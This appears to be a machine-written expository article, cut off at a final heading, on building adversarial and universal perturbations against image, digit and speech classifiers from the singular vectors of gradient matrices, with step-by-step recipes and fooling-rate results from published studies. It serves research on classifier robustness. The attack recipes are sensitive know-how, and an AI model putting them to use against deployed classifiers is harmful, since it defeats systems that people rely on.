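# Finding adversarial attack directions from the singular vectors of model gradients

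## Gradients, decision boundaries and perturbations confined to a subspace

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, switch its answer. Most of the research concerns images. A picture with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space, and the perturbation is a vector added to that point. A vector too short for the eye to notice is often enough to change the label. An attacker who knows how the classifier's output responds to each pixel can easily find such a vector for one picture. More surprisingly, a few directions computed once from a sample of pictures may also work against most other pictures, which would save the attacker computation. Whether they do depends on the geometry of the boundaries between classes, which is simplest when there are two classes and the boundary is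 flat.

### The linear classifier

Let f(x) = w·x − b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a number. The classifier labels x positive when f(x) is above zero and negative otherwise. Its decision boundary, where the label switches, is the hyperplane w·x = b. Moving along this hyperplane leaves w·x unchanged, so w is perpendicular to it. The unit vector along w is called the boundary normal.

Take an input x on the positive side and add a perturbation r. The score becomes f(x) + w·r, which reaches zero when w·r = −f(x). The dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, and equals it only when they are parallel. So r must be at least f(x)/‖w‖ long, and exactly one vector of that length does the job:

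r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

The shortest perturbation that changes the label is therefore parallel to w, and its length, f(x)/‖w‖, is the margin of x. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases its attack on this step.

Suppose the attacker is restricted to a subspace V, the set of all linear combinations of k chosen directions. The projection of w onto V, written Π_V w, is the part of w that lies inside V. The rest of w is perpendicular to everything in V, so w·r equals (Π_V w)·r for any r in V, and the argument above holds with Π_V w in place of w. The shortest perturbation in V that reaches the boundary points along Π_V w and has length f(x)/‖Π_V w‖. If w has length 1, restricting the perturbation to V multiplies its length by 1/‖Π_V w‖. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derive the same ratio for each pair of classes in a multiclass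 linear classifier. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and the margin is 1, an attacker who can change only the first coordinate has to move it by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If V is perpendicular to w, no perturbation in V reaches the boundary.

The alignment of V with the normal is the length of the projected unit vector, a number between 0 and 1. Alignment matters because attackers work under an attack budget ε, the largest perturbation size allowed in a stated norm, usually the Euclidean length (ℓ2) or the largest change to any single coordinate (ℓ∞). The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes under a perturbation within the budget, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

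For the linear classifier with unit w, an input flips when its margin is at most ε‖Π_V w‖, so the fooling rate is the share of inputs with margins that small. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) proves this for inputs on the positive side and then considers random subspaces. If V is a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, ‖Π_V w‖ is about √(k/d). For example, if b = 0 and the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 10,000 dimensions, a typical input has length about 100. By the paper's formula, perturbations confined to a random 100-dimensional subspace, with a budget of ε = 10, then flip about 68% of the positive inputs.

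### From a flat boundary to a network

In a neural network, the input gradient ∇f(x) takes the place of w. It is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to each input coordinate, and it changes from one input to the next. For a small perturbation r, f(x + r) is approximately f(x) + ∇f(x)·r, so the linear results carry over as first-order estimates. The margin becomes f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, and alignment becomes the length of the projection of the unit gradient ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ onto V. With more than two classes, the network computes one score per class and picks the highest. In that case, f is the difference between the current class's score and a rival's, and the rival with the smallest margin gives the nearest estimated boundary.

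DeepFool applies the linear step, recomputes the gradients at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. On two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations whose length averaged 0.27% (CaffeNet) and 0.19% (GoogLeNet) of the image's length. The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, so the true distances to the decision boundary may be smaller.

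Neural networks also require larger adversarial perturbations when these are confined to a random subspace. Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation inside a random subspace and compared it with the smallest unrestricted one, averaging over 1,000 samples for each of four image classifiers. The linear theory predicts a ratio of √(d/k). For k between d/100 and d/4, the average ratio was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. Individual images varied more, especially when d/100 was only about eight directions, as in the MNIST dataset of small handwritten digits. The close agreement of the averages with the theory suggests that the decision boundaries of these networks are nearly flat on the scale of the perturbations.

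The gradient at x may differ in direction from the boundary normal, because it is computed at x and not on the boundary. The minimal perturbation r(x) is normal to the boundary at x + r(x), where it lands (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*). This is because the shortest path from a point to a smooth surface meets the surface at a right angle. Otherwise, sliding the landing point slightly along the surface would shorten the path.

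Suppose the negative region is the unit ball, with f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)/2. For an input outside the ball, the margin underestimates the distance to the boundary, but the direction is right because every gradient points straight out from the centre. An input at distance 2 from the centre is 1 away from the boundary, but its margin is 0.75. At distance 1.1 from the centre, the true distance to the boundary is 0.1 and the margin is 0.095, so the estimate improves as the input approaches the boundary. If the ball is stretched into an ellipsoid, the direction is also wrong, except for inputs on the ellipsoid's axes.

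For smooth boundaries in general, the error shrinks as x approaches the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, restate an earlier theorem that, for any chosen angle, there is a distance from the boundary within which the gradient at x and the normal at the nearest boundary point differ by less than that angle. The theorem does not give this distance for any actual network, and their measurements suggest that it can be very small. On a ResNet-18, a standard image network, they compared DeepFool's perturbations with the normals at the points where those perturbations cross the boundary. A minimal perturbation would have a cosine of 1 with the normal, but the measured cosines did not cluster near 1. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, a correction that turns the perturbation towards the normal cut its median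 length from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised the number of gradient evaluations from 14 to 32. Steps along uncorrected gradients therefore reach the boundary, but the median perturbation was at least 50% longer than necessary in this comparison.

The approximation fails altogether for some networks. In gradient masking, the gradients at the data points are useless for finding adversarial examples even though such examples lie close by. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand a single step along the sign of the loss gradient. Its accuracy was 71% on clean images and 77% after such a step with a budget of 8/255 per pixel, but a many-step attack with the same budget reduced it to zero. In masked networks, the loss rises steeply next to the data point and then drops again, so the initial gradient leads away from the useful directions. A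 method that collects gradients at data points would presumably collect misleading gradients from such a network.

### Three attackers

The amount of computation needed to attack each new input depends on what the attacker may vary. An attacker with the most freedom can choose any perturbation within the budget for each input, which usually means computing gradients or solving an optimisation problem every time.

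A more restricted attacker fixes k directions in advance. For each input, this attacker can choose how much of each direction to use, and with which sign, but must stay within the subspace the directions span. The most restricted attacker adds the same vector, with the same sign, to every input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) called this vector a universal perturbation and required that its norm stay within a budget and that it change the label of at least a share 1 − δ of inputs. Their ImageNet budgets were 2,000 in ℓ2 norm and 10 in ℓ∞ norm, about 4% of an average image's norm in each case (about 50,000 and 250).

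With equal budgets, an attacker limited to one fixed vector can never do better than one who can choose any perturbation in a subspace containing that vector, and neither can do better than an unrestricted attacker. The first two can differ even when k = 1, because the subspace attacker can still choose the sign for each input. Consider a linear classifier with two equally common classes. With enough budget, an attacker who can move inputs either way along w can flip all of them. Adding the same vector v to every input pushes one class towards the boundary and the other away from it, so at most half of the inputs flip. With many classes, fixing the sign need not halve the fooling rate, since an input may have boundaries on several sides. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues distinguish universal directions from universal vectors in their 2017 analysis. Dohmatob and colleagues call the k = 1 case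 "universal", but their fooling rate lets the sign vary and counts only inputs that start on the positive side. A result about that case therefore does not automatically hold for a fixed vector.

The free attacker always does best, but the other two are justified by needing less work. A universal perturbation has to be computed only once. Attacking a new image then takes a single addition, with no gradient and no further access to the model. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) regard such perturbations as more practical to deploy for this reason in their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. Using a fixed vector also weakens the attack less than one would guess, since vectors of this kind change the labels that models assign to most ImageNet photographs.

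Restricting an attack to a subspace reduces the number of queries needed in a black-box attack, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model and compute its gradients. Estimating a full gradient from outputs by changing one coordinate at a time takes at least one query per coordinate, and ImageNet inputs have about 150,000 coordinates. A k-dimensional subspace has only k directions to test. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, a black-box attack that perturbs as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates of an ImageNet picture and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

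Choosing the directions well should allow a far smaller k. By the √(d/k) rule, a random subspace of 100 directions in a space of 150,000 requires a perturbation about 39 times as long as the shortest one. If the 100 directions had an alignment of 0.5 with the normals, the factor would be 2. Such directions are hard to find because every input has its own normal, and the same 100 directions must align well with nearly all of them.

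### Finding the directions that a set of vectors share

The singular value decomposition is the standard tool for this. Given n vectors, it finds the line through the origin that maximizes the sum of the squared lengths of the vectors' projections onto it. It then finds the best line perpendicular to the first, then the best line perpendicular to both, and so on. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix, the unit vectors along these lines are the right singular vectors, and the square root of the sum for each line is the corresponding singular value.

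The singular values show how much the vectors have in common. For a linear classifier, every gradient equals w, so after normalisation one singular value is √n and the rest are zero. If the n vectors were mutually perpendicular unit vectors, every singular value would be 1, and no line in their span would fit them better than any other. Networks fall between these two cases. Reversing the sign of any vector leaves the squared projections, and hence the right singular vectors, unchanged. The decomposition therefore determines each direction only up to sign, and constructing a universal perturbation from it still requires choosing the sign.

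The attacker computes the classifier's input gradient at each of n data points and usually scales every gradient to length 1. Stacking the gradients as rows gives the n × d gradient matrix, whose top k right singular vectors span the gradient subspace. The attacker then either scales a single vector from this subspace to the budget and adds it to every input, or searches the subspace separately for each input. Both methods assume that gradients at the sampled points are good enough substitutes for the boundary normals at other points, and that those normals are concentrated in few enough directions for k to be much smaller than d.

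## Building the gradient matrix and taking its singular vectors

To build a gradient subspace, an attacker needs a trained classifier, a sample of inputs and a standard linear algebra routine. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples*, describe the simplest version, which they call SVD-Universal and which returns a single direction. To obtain k directions, the attacker takes almost the same steps:

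1. Choose n inputs, for example images from a test set.
2. For each input xᵢ, compute one vector aᵢ that indicates how to change the classifier's answer, such as an input gradient.
3. Divide each vector by its length, so that uᵢ = aᵢ/‖aᵢ‖ has length 1.
4. Stack the unit vectors as the rows of an n × d matrix G.
5. Compute the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the right singular vectors v₁, v₂, …, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ….
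6. Keep v₁, …, v_k. Their span is the gradient subspace.

Some authors describe the same calculation in terms of eigenvectors. The right singular vectors of G are the eigenvectors of GᵀG/n, the uncentred second-moment matrix of the unit gradients, and its eigenvalues are σⱼ²/n. Because every row of G has length 1, the eigenvalues sum to 1. The sum of the k largest is the captured share, s_k, which equals the average squared length of the unit gradients' projections onto the gradient subspace.

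### What to put in the rows

The gradient of a score difference most closely matches the theory, since for a linear classifier it is parallel to the boundary normal. With more than two classes, the attacker must choose which scores to compare. For attacks that target a particular wrong class, *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) subtracts the highest score among the other classes from the target class's score.

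The model that Li and colleagues attack returns only a label, so they cannot compute this gradient on it. Instead, they average the gradients from five other ImageNet networks for each image. They reason that the main gradient directions depend mostly on the dataset and are fairly stable from one model to another.

The gradient of the loss is easier to obtain, since every training program already computes it. Its relation to the score differences follows from a short calculation. Let f_j be the score of class j, p_j the probability the network assigns to that class, and y the label. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, and its gradient is

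∇L = Σ p_j ∇(f_j − f_y), summed over all classes j other than y.

With two classes, the sum has a single term, so the normalised loss gradient equals the normalised gradient of the score difference up to sign, and the singular vectors are the same. With many classes, the loss gradient is a sum of the directions towards all the rivals, weighted by their probabilities. It is close to a single boundary normal when one rival has most of the remaining probability, but that rival's boundary is not always the nearest.

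The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces each coordinate of the loss gradient with its sign, +1 or −1. If each pixel may change by at most ε, shifting every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign raises the loss as much as possible, to first order. But using the sign pattern as a row of the matrix distorts the gradient, because a pixel with a tiny derivative counts as much as one with a large derivative. The cosine between a gradient g and its sign pattern is the sum of the absolute values of g's coordinates divided by √d‖g‖, where d is the number of coordinates. This is about 0.8 if the coordinates look like Gaussian noise, and about 0.1 if 1% of them are equally large and the rest are negligible but nonzero.

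The matrix can also be built from DeepFool's perturbations. In their first paper on universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues normalised the minimal perturbation for each of n validation images and used these vectors as the columns of a matrix, the transpose of the layout above. The vectors approximate normals to the decision boundary at the boundary rather than at the data points. DeepFool also finds a nearby rival class by itself, but it computes many gradients for each image.

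Kamath and colleagues compared three kinds of matrix row on ImageNet. For each kind, they built the matrix from 64 validation images, took its top singular vector and added it to the validation images. The table gives the fooling rates for a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 64, about 14% of an average image's norm.

| Rows of the matrix | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | 34% | 38% | 28% |
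| Sign of the loss gradient (FGSM) | 31% | 30% | 24% |
| Minimal perturbation (DeepFool) | 37% | 33% | 29% |

The sign patterns did worst on all three networks, and also at the smaller norms of 32 and 18. The comparison puts them at some disadvantage, since FGSM is designed for a limit on each pixel and not on the ℓ2 norm. Neither of the other two was consistently better, and gaps of a few points could easily come from the choice of 64 images, so these results suggest that DeepFool's extra gradients add little benefit.

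Raw gradients can also be noisy. In networks built from piecewise linear units, they change abruptly from one small region of the input space to the next. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) therefore multiplies each gradient by an attribution map, an estimate of how much each part of the input contributed to the model's decision, before constructing the subspace. It computes these gradients using a publicly available reference model and an auxiliary dataset, so the attacker needs neither the victim model nor its training data. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) smooths the function under attack and then takes its gradient at each sample. Its inputs are noisy received signals from which a network recovers a message, and the attack direction again comes from the second-moment matrix of the gradients.

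### Long and short gradients

If the attacker skips step 3, each unit vector uᵢ enters the second-moment matrix with weight ‖aᵢ‖². A few long gradients can then outweigh all the others. Suppose 99 inputs have gradients of length 1 along one axis, and one input has a gradient of length 10 along another. The squared lengths add up to 99 on the first axis and 100 on the second, so the top singular vector points along the second axis and is useless against 99 of the 100 inputs. After normalisation, the totals are 99 and 1, and the top singular vector points along the first axis.

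Keeping the gradients' lengths is reasonable for a different objective. In *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019) look for the perturbation of limited length that maximises the average squared change in the loss. To first order, this change is the dot product of the perturbation with the loss gradient, so the best direction is the top eigenvector of the second-moment matrix of the unnormalised gradients. Statisticians call the span of the leading eigenvectors an active subspace, a standard tool for finding the few input combinations that most affect a complicated function. This objective differs from the fooling rate, which measures how many labels flip, because a large change in the loss on a few inputs does not flip many labels.

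The difference matters most for loss gradients, whose length depends on the network's confidence. In the two-class case, the formula above makes the loss gradient 1 − p_y times as long as the score-difference gradient. If two inputs have equally long score-difference gradients, but p_y is 0.5 for the first and 0.999 for the second, the first has a loss gradient 500 times as long and therefore 250,000 times the weight. This weighting has some merit, because inputs on which the network is undecided tend to lie near the boundary and are the easiest to flip. However, if y is the true label, the inputs the network already gets wrong have the greatest weight.

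Normalisation has the opposite weakness of giving tiny gradients as much influence as any others, even when rounding error has largely determined their direction. A gradient of exactly zero has no direction, so the attacker has to drop it. Gradients of score differences avoid much of this trouble because they lack the factor 1 − p_y and so do not shrink merely because the network is confident.

The length of a DeepFool row is the input's estimated distance to the boundary, so without normalisation the inputs that are hardest to flip would dominate the matrix. Normalisation gives every input equal weight, even those too far from the boundary for any perturbation within the budget to flip.

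### Why the mean should stay in

Principal component analysis (PCA), the most familiar use of the singular value decomposition, first subtracts the mean from the data because it measures how the data vary around their average. An attacker wants to find what the gradients have in common, which may be their average, so subtracting it could remove what the attacker is looking for.

A small made-up example, which comes from none of the papers, shows how much can go wrong. Take four unit gradients in three dimensions: (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). All four point mainly or partly along the first axis. Their uncentred second-moment matrix has the rows

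(0.66, 0, 0.12), (0, 0.18, 0), (0.12, 0, 0.16).

Its eigenvalues are about 0.687, 0.18 and 0.133. The top direction, about (0.975, 0, 0.222), is well aligned with all four gradients, with inner products of 0.975, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.76.

Now subtract the mean gradient, (0.8, 0, 0.2), before forming the matrix. The rows become

(0.02, 0, −0.04), (0, 0.18, 0), (−0.04, 0, 0.12),

with eigenvalues of 0.18, about 0.134 and about 0.006. The top direction is now (0, 1, 0). It is perpendicular to the first and fourth gradients and has inner products of 0.6 and −0.6 with the other two. The average squared projection onto the top direction has fallen from 0.687 to 0.18. Keeping a second direction does not repair the damage: two centred directions capture 0.32 of the gradients' squared length, and two uncentred directions capture 0.867.

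The published descriptions are inconsistent about whether the matrix is centred. In their appendix, Dohmatob and colleagues define it as the uncentred matrix JᵀJ/n, where the rows of J are the unit gradients. For their experiments, which use the top eigenvector from 1,000 inputs, they give the formula for the centred covariance matrix. Their theorem on how well the leading directions align with the gradients relies on an identity that holds in general only for the uncentred version. For a linear classifier, all their unit gradients are equal, so the centred matrix is zero and has no top direction, even though w is a perfect attack direction. This linear example is a direct calculation, not a result from their paper.

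Centring does not always destroy the useful direction. In the experiments of Dohmatob and colleagues, the largest eigenvalue was still far larger than the rest for each model. The effect of centring depends partly on the signs of the rows. Suppose the rows are loss gradients from a two-class linear classifier, taken at equally many correctly labelled inputs from each class. Half of the unit gradients are w and half are −w, so the mean is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. Dohmatob and colleagues instead take score gradients, and only at inputs on the positive side of the boundary, so the shared direction keeps one sign and can end up in the mean. Leaving the mean in avoids this problem, because changing the sign of a row does not change the right singular vectors of the uncentred matrix. Li and colleagues call their decomposition PCA but do not specify whether they subtracted the mean.

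### Computing the decomposition

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528 coordinates, so GᵀG would have about 23 billion entries and take up about 90 gigabytes in single precision. To avoid forming this matrix, Cui and colleagues decompose the gradient matrix G directly.

When n is far below d, the n × n matrix K = GGᵀ is enough. Its entries are the inner products uᵢ·uⱼ between pairs of unit gradients. Let z be a unit eigenvector of K with a nonzero eigenvalue σ². Then

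GᵀG(Gᵀz) = Gᵀ(GGᵀz) = σ²Gᵀz,

so Gᵀz is an eigenvector of the large matrix with the same eigenvalue. Its length is σ, and dividing by σ gives the right singular vector v = Gᵀz/σ. With 1,000 gradients, K has only a million entries. Computing them takes about n²d, or 150 billion, multiplications, which is a small job for a modern computer. A full decomposition of the d × d matrix would take on the order of d³, about 3 × 10¹⁵. With 64 images, the attacker spends far more computation on the gradients than on decomposing them.

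Because v = Gᵀz/σ, each singular vector is a weighted sum of the sampled gradients. A sample of n inputs can therefore yield at most n directions, however large d is.

This shortcut stops helping when n is also large. Li and colleagues used gradients from 280,000 images. (They say the images are part of the ImageNet validation set, but the standard validation set has only 50,000.) Their gradient matrix has about 42 billion entries, and K would have about 78 billion. They used a randomised algorithm to approximate the leading directions.

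In the usual form of this algorithm, the attacker multiplies G by a d × ℓ matrix of random numbers, Ω, where ℓ is slightly larger than k. Each column of GΩ is a random mixture of the columns of G, dominated by the directions with large singular values. The attacker makes these ℓ columns orthonormal to form Q, then computes an exact singular value decomposition of the much smaller ℓ × d matrix QᵀG. Its leading right singular vectors approximate those of G. Both multiplications process G a few rows at a time, so the whole matrix never has to fit in memory. Li and colleagues therefore stored G by rows, which is easy because each image's gradient is independent of the others.

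Cui and colleagues use a method called frequent directions, which does not store the gradients at all. It keeps a d × r table S, where r is the number of directions to track, and fills it with the first r gradients. The attacker then repeats three operations:

1. Compute the singular vectors and singular values of S.
2. Subtract the smallest squared singular value, σᵣ², from all the squared singular values, and rebuild S as the singular vectors scaled by the reduced values. The last column is now zero.
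3. Put the gradient of a new input in the empty column.

Each subtraction takes the same amount from every direction, so a direction that appears in only a few gradients soon shrinks toward zero, while later gradients keep adding to one that many of them share. Storage falls from order d² to order dr. Cui and colleagues put the computation at order dr², compared with d²r for the large matrix, but the algorithm needs a new decomposition for every gradient it adds. The subtractions also make the singular values too small, which matters if the attacker uses them to choose k.

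### How many inputs and how many directions

A small sample seems to be enough to find a single direction. Kamath and colleagues found that the top singular vector from 64 ImageNet images, about 0.13% of the validation set, worked as well as those from 128 or 1,024 images. On CIFAR-10, 100 images gave results comparable to those from 500 or 10,000.

They also prove a theorem about the sample size. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix over the whole data distribution, and let the second eigenvalue be smaller by at least γλ. For any ε below γ, a sample of order (1/ε²)(1/λ) log d gives, with constant probability, a top singular vector within ε/γ of the true one, up to sign. The required sample grows only logarithmically with the dimension d and is smaller when the gradients align more closely. The theorem leaves the constant factor unspecified, so the evidence that 64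 images suffice is experimental. With λ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and d = 150,528, for example, the expression comes to about 2,400 before that factor.

The gap γ matters because the top singular vector is unstable when the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal. A slightly different sample could then produce a quite different mixture of the two leading directions. The plane they span may still be stable, which favours an attacker who can search a subspace over one who relies on v₁ alone.

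Keeping more directions requires gradients from more inputs. Li and colleagues kept 9,408 directions, one sixteenth of d = 150,528. Their gradient subspace did no better than two subspaces of the same size that they built from smooth or low-frequency patterns, without gradients. They suspect that even 280,000 gradients were too few to find the best directions in such a large space.

The choice of k depends on the attack. A universal perturbation built from the top singular vector needs k = 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the first 100 singular vectors of their matrix of normals, without giving a rule for choosing that number. They also plotted the singular values next to those of a matrix of random unit vectors, and an attacker could use that comparison to choose a cut-off. When n is far below d, random unit vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, and by random matrix theory,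 the singular values of their matrix lie roughly between 1 − √(n/d) and 1 + √(n/d). For 1,000 vectors in 150,528 dimensions, that range is 0.92 to 1.08. In that case, a singular value well above 1.08 indicates a direction that the gradients share more than chance would explain.

Cui and colleagues choose the smallest k for which the k largest eigenvalues make up at least a target share, 1 − ε, of the total, where ε is a tolerance the user sets (0.05 in one of their experiments). In the four-gradient example, the largest uncentred eigenvalue makes up 0.687 of the total, and the two largest make up 0.867. A target of 0.8 therefore gives k = 2, and a target of 0.9 gives k = 3.

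The formula used in practice is looser than this definition. It compares the square root of the share with 1 − ε, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires a share of only about 0.90. In the example, the square root of 0.867 is 0.93, so two directions meet a target of 0.9 instead of three. The formula also divides by the sum over only the r directions that the algorithm tracks, which overstates the share if the remaining directions are not negligible.

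In a black-box attack, each additional direction costs queries. Li and colleagues estimate the gradient at a point on the boundary by testing B small random perturbations from the subspace. They add up the perturbations that produce the wanted label and subtract the others. If the perturbations are mutually perpendicular and very small, their theorem gives the expected cosine between this estimate and the true gradient as

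cρ√(B/k),

where ρ is the alignment of the subspace with the gradient at that point, and c is a number between 2/π and 1. With B = 100 queries in the full ImageNet space, the cosine is only about 0.02. For a subspace with k = 9,408 and ρ = 0.5, they put it at about 0.06, but their formula gives at most 0.052, and about 0.04 with the value that c takes in high dimensions. The subspace therefore doubles the cosine.

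A random subspace gives no such gain, because its alignment ρ is about √(k/d) and k cancels out of the formula. For a gradient subspace, the average of ρ² is s_k, the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, if the sampled gradients are representative of those at the boundary. The squared cosine is then roughly proportional to s_k/k, the mean of those eigenvalues, which never rises as k grows. By this calculation, which goes beyond what Li and colleagues prove, the estimate is most accurate at the smallest k the theorem allows. This is B, the number of perturbations, because the perturbations must be mutually perpendicular and a k-dimensional subspace has room for only k of them.

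A smaller subspace makes the gradient easier to estimate but usually lengthens the perturbation needed to reach the boundary, because that length grows as 1/ρ and dropping directions cannot increase ρ. An attacker with few queries and a large perturbation budget should therefore choose a smaller k than one with many queries and a small perturbation budget.

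## How much of the boundary normals a few singular vectors capture

A gradient subspace helps an attacker only if most inputs have boundary normals that lie largely inside it. The singular value decomposition does not guarantee this, because it returns k directions for any set of vectors, even vectors with nothing in common. Researchers have tested whether this holds for real classifiers by measuring how fast the singular values fall, and by adding random vectors from the subspace to inputs and counting how many labels change.

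### The first measurement

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did both at the end of their first paper on universal perturbations. They had found single vectors that change the labels of most ImageNet photographs and wanted to explain why such vectors exist.

By the √(d/k) rule with k = 1, random noise must be about √d times as long as the distance from an image to the decision boundary to change the image's label. "Universal adversarial perturbations" puts this length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. If the normals at different images were unrelated, even the best universal perturbation would have to be about that long. But the paper's universal perturbation for CaffeNet had an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 and fooled the network on 85% of the validation images, so the normals had to be related.

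The singular values of their matrix of normalised minimal perturbations fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. They concluded that a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions contains most of the normals.

They then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors, scaled it to a norm of 2,000 and added it to images not used in the decomposition. This changed the labels of nearly 38% of those images, while random vectors of the same norm from the whole input space changed only 10%.

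This paper used the decomposition only for diagnosis, and its attack algorithm never computes a singular vector. The algorithm goes through the images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's predicted label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra step that does, then shrinks the total if it exceeds the budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap between 38% and 85% to this search for a good direction, since their test vector was drawn at random.

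A random vector from a subspace usually moves an image much less far toward the boundary than the best vector of the same length. If a normal has alignment ρ with a k-dimensional subspace, a random vector of length ε from that subspace typically has a component of about ερ/√k along the normal, while the best vector for that image has a component of ερ. With ε = 2,000 and k = 100, these are 200ρ and 2,000ρ. Half of the random vectors also point away from the boundary.

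The same arithmetic shows why the 38% fooling rate cannot be converted into the share of the normals' squared length that the first 100 directions capture. With d = 150,528, the figure of 20,000 for random noise implies that a typical image is about 50 from the boundary. An unrestricted random vector of norm 2,000 moves an image only about 5 along its normal, a tenth of the typical distance to the boundary, yet 10% of the images changed label. Some images must therefore be much closer to a boundary than the typical one, or the boundaries must be less simple than one flat surface per image. The fooling rate depends on the distance to the boundary and the boundary's shape as well as on alignment. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plot the singular values but do not report the captured share.

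What counts as a small number of directions also matters. In a linear classifier with L classes and weight vectors w₁, …, w_L, every boundary normal is parallel to a difference wᵢ − wⱼ. These differences span at most L − 1 dimensions, or 999 for ImageNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted in 2017 that capturing the normals of deep networks typically takes more dimensions than there are classes. A hundred directions would then miss part of the normals of an ImageNet network, and the subspace is low-dimensional only compared with the input's 150,000 coordinates.

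Shared normals appear to explain universal perturbations only partly. When LeNet, a small convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-10, random vectors from the span of the leading normals fooled it on fewer images than random vectors from a subspace chosen for the curvature of the boundary.

### Handwritten digits

Two later studies repeated the random-vector test in other settings. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) built one perturbation for each class directly from a network's weights. To examine why this works, they computed the singular vectors of a matrix whose columns were FGSM perturbations, one for each image in part of the MNIST test set, and measured fooling rates on the other part.

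The experiment compared two networks trained on MNIST. The first had ordinary training and 99.3% test accuracy. Its singular values fell quickly, and random vectors from the span of its first five singular vectors, scaled to an ℓ∞ bound, fooled it on 36% of images on average. The second had adversarial training, in which the training images include adversarial examples. Its singular values fell more slowly, and vectors chosen the same way fooled it on 1.7% of images on average.

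For comparison, Gupta and colleagues put the fooling rate of a random perturbation at 8% to 10%. The 36% is not comparable to the CaffeNet result, although the two figures look close. The digit experiment used 5 directions in a space of 784 dimensions and limited the change to each pixel, while the CaffeNet experiment used 100 directions in a space of about 150,000 dimensions and limited the perturbation's total length. The matrices also hold different kinds of vectors, with FGSM perturbations for the digits and minimal perturbations for CaffeNet.

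Gupta and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes the shared directions. A lower fooling rate alone would not establish this, because adversarial training also tends to move the boundary away from the data, which lowers the fooling rate even if the normals are as concentrated as before. The singular values are better evidence because they come from FGSM perturbations, which all have practically the same length regardless of distance from the boundary.

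Another of their measurements supports this. For each pair of digits, they collected points that the network scored equally for both digits and fitted a hyperplane to them. A good fit means that the boundary between the two digits is nearly flat, so all its normals are nearly parallel. In the ordinary network, 38 of 81 boundaries had a predicted R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the adversarially trained network, none did, and most values were close to zero.

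The 1.7% applies only to an attacker who picks a random vector and adds it to every image. Dohmatob and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network on MNIST by searching random subspaces separately for each digit. They found that the training lowered the fooling rate only slightly.

### Speech commands

In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) ran the test on a network that sorts short recordings into 12 classes, such as "yes", "left" and "stop". Each recording consists of 16,000 numbers, which a fixed program converts into 3,960 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) before they reach the network. These coefficients describe how the sound's spectrum changes over time.

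Vadillo and colleagues computed a DeepFool perturbation for each recording. In the raw waveform, the singular values of these perturbations fell no faster than those of random noise, so the perturbations had no small set of directions in common. Timing may be the reason, though the researchers did not test this. Two copies of the same sound that start a few milliseconds apart can be nearly perpendicular as vectors of 16,000 numbers.

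They then decomposed the changes that the perturbations caused in the MFCCs instead. This time the singular values fell steeply, and fewer than about 150 directions held most of the information. But the singular values also fell steeply for random noise added to the waveform. The conversion to MFCCs evidently creates correlations of its own, so a steep spectrum can arise without any connection to the decision boundary.

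The fooling rates did differ between the two cases. Vadillo and colleagues drew random vectors from the span of the leading singular vectors and scaled them to a norm of 100, about the size of the changes that their universal perturbations cause in the MFCCs. The average fooling rate was about 48% with up to 100 singular vectors of the adversarial perturbations, and 17% with those of the random noise. This control is stricter than the one for CaffeNet, where the comparison vectors came from the whole input space, because here both subspaces reflect the correlations that the conversion to MFCCs creates.

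When they used 500 singular vectors of the adversarial perturbations, the rate dropped to about 18%. They infer that the later singular vectors add no relevant information. Some of this drop would occur anyway, because going from 100 to 500 dimensions makes a random vector's typical component along a normal about 2.2 times smaller, even if both subspaces fully contain the normal. However, they also tested the singular vectors one at a time, and roughly the first 50 were the most effective, which supports their inference.

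### Current architectures

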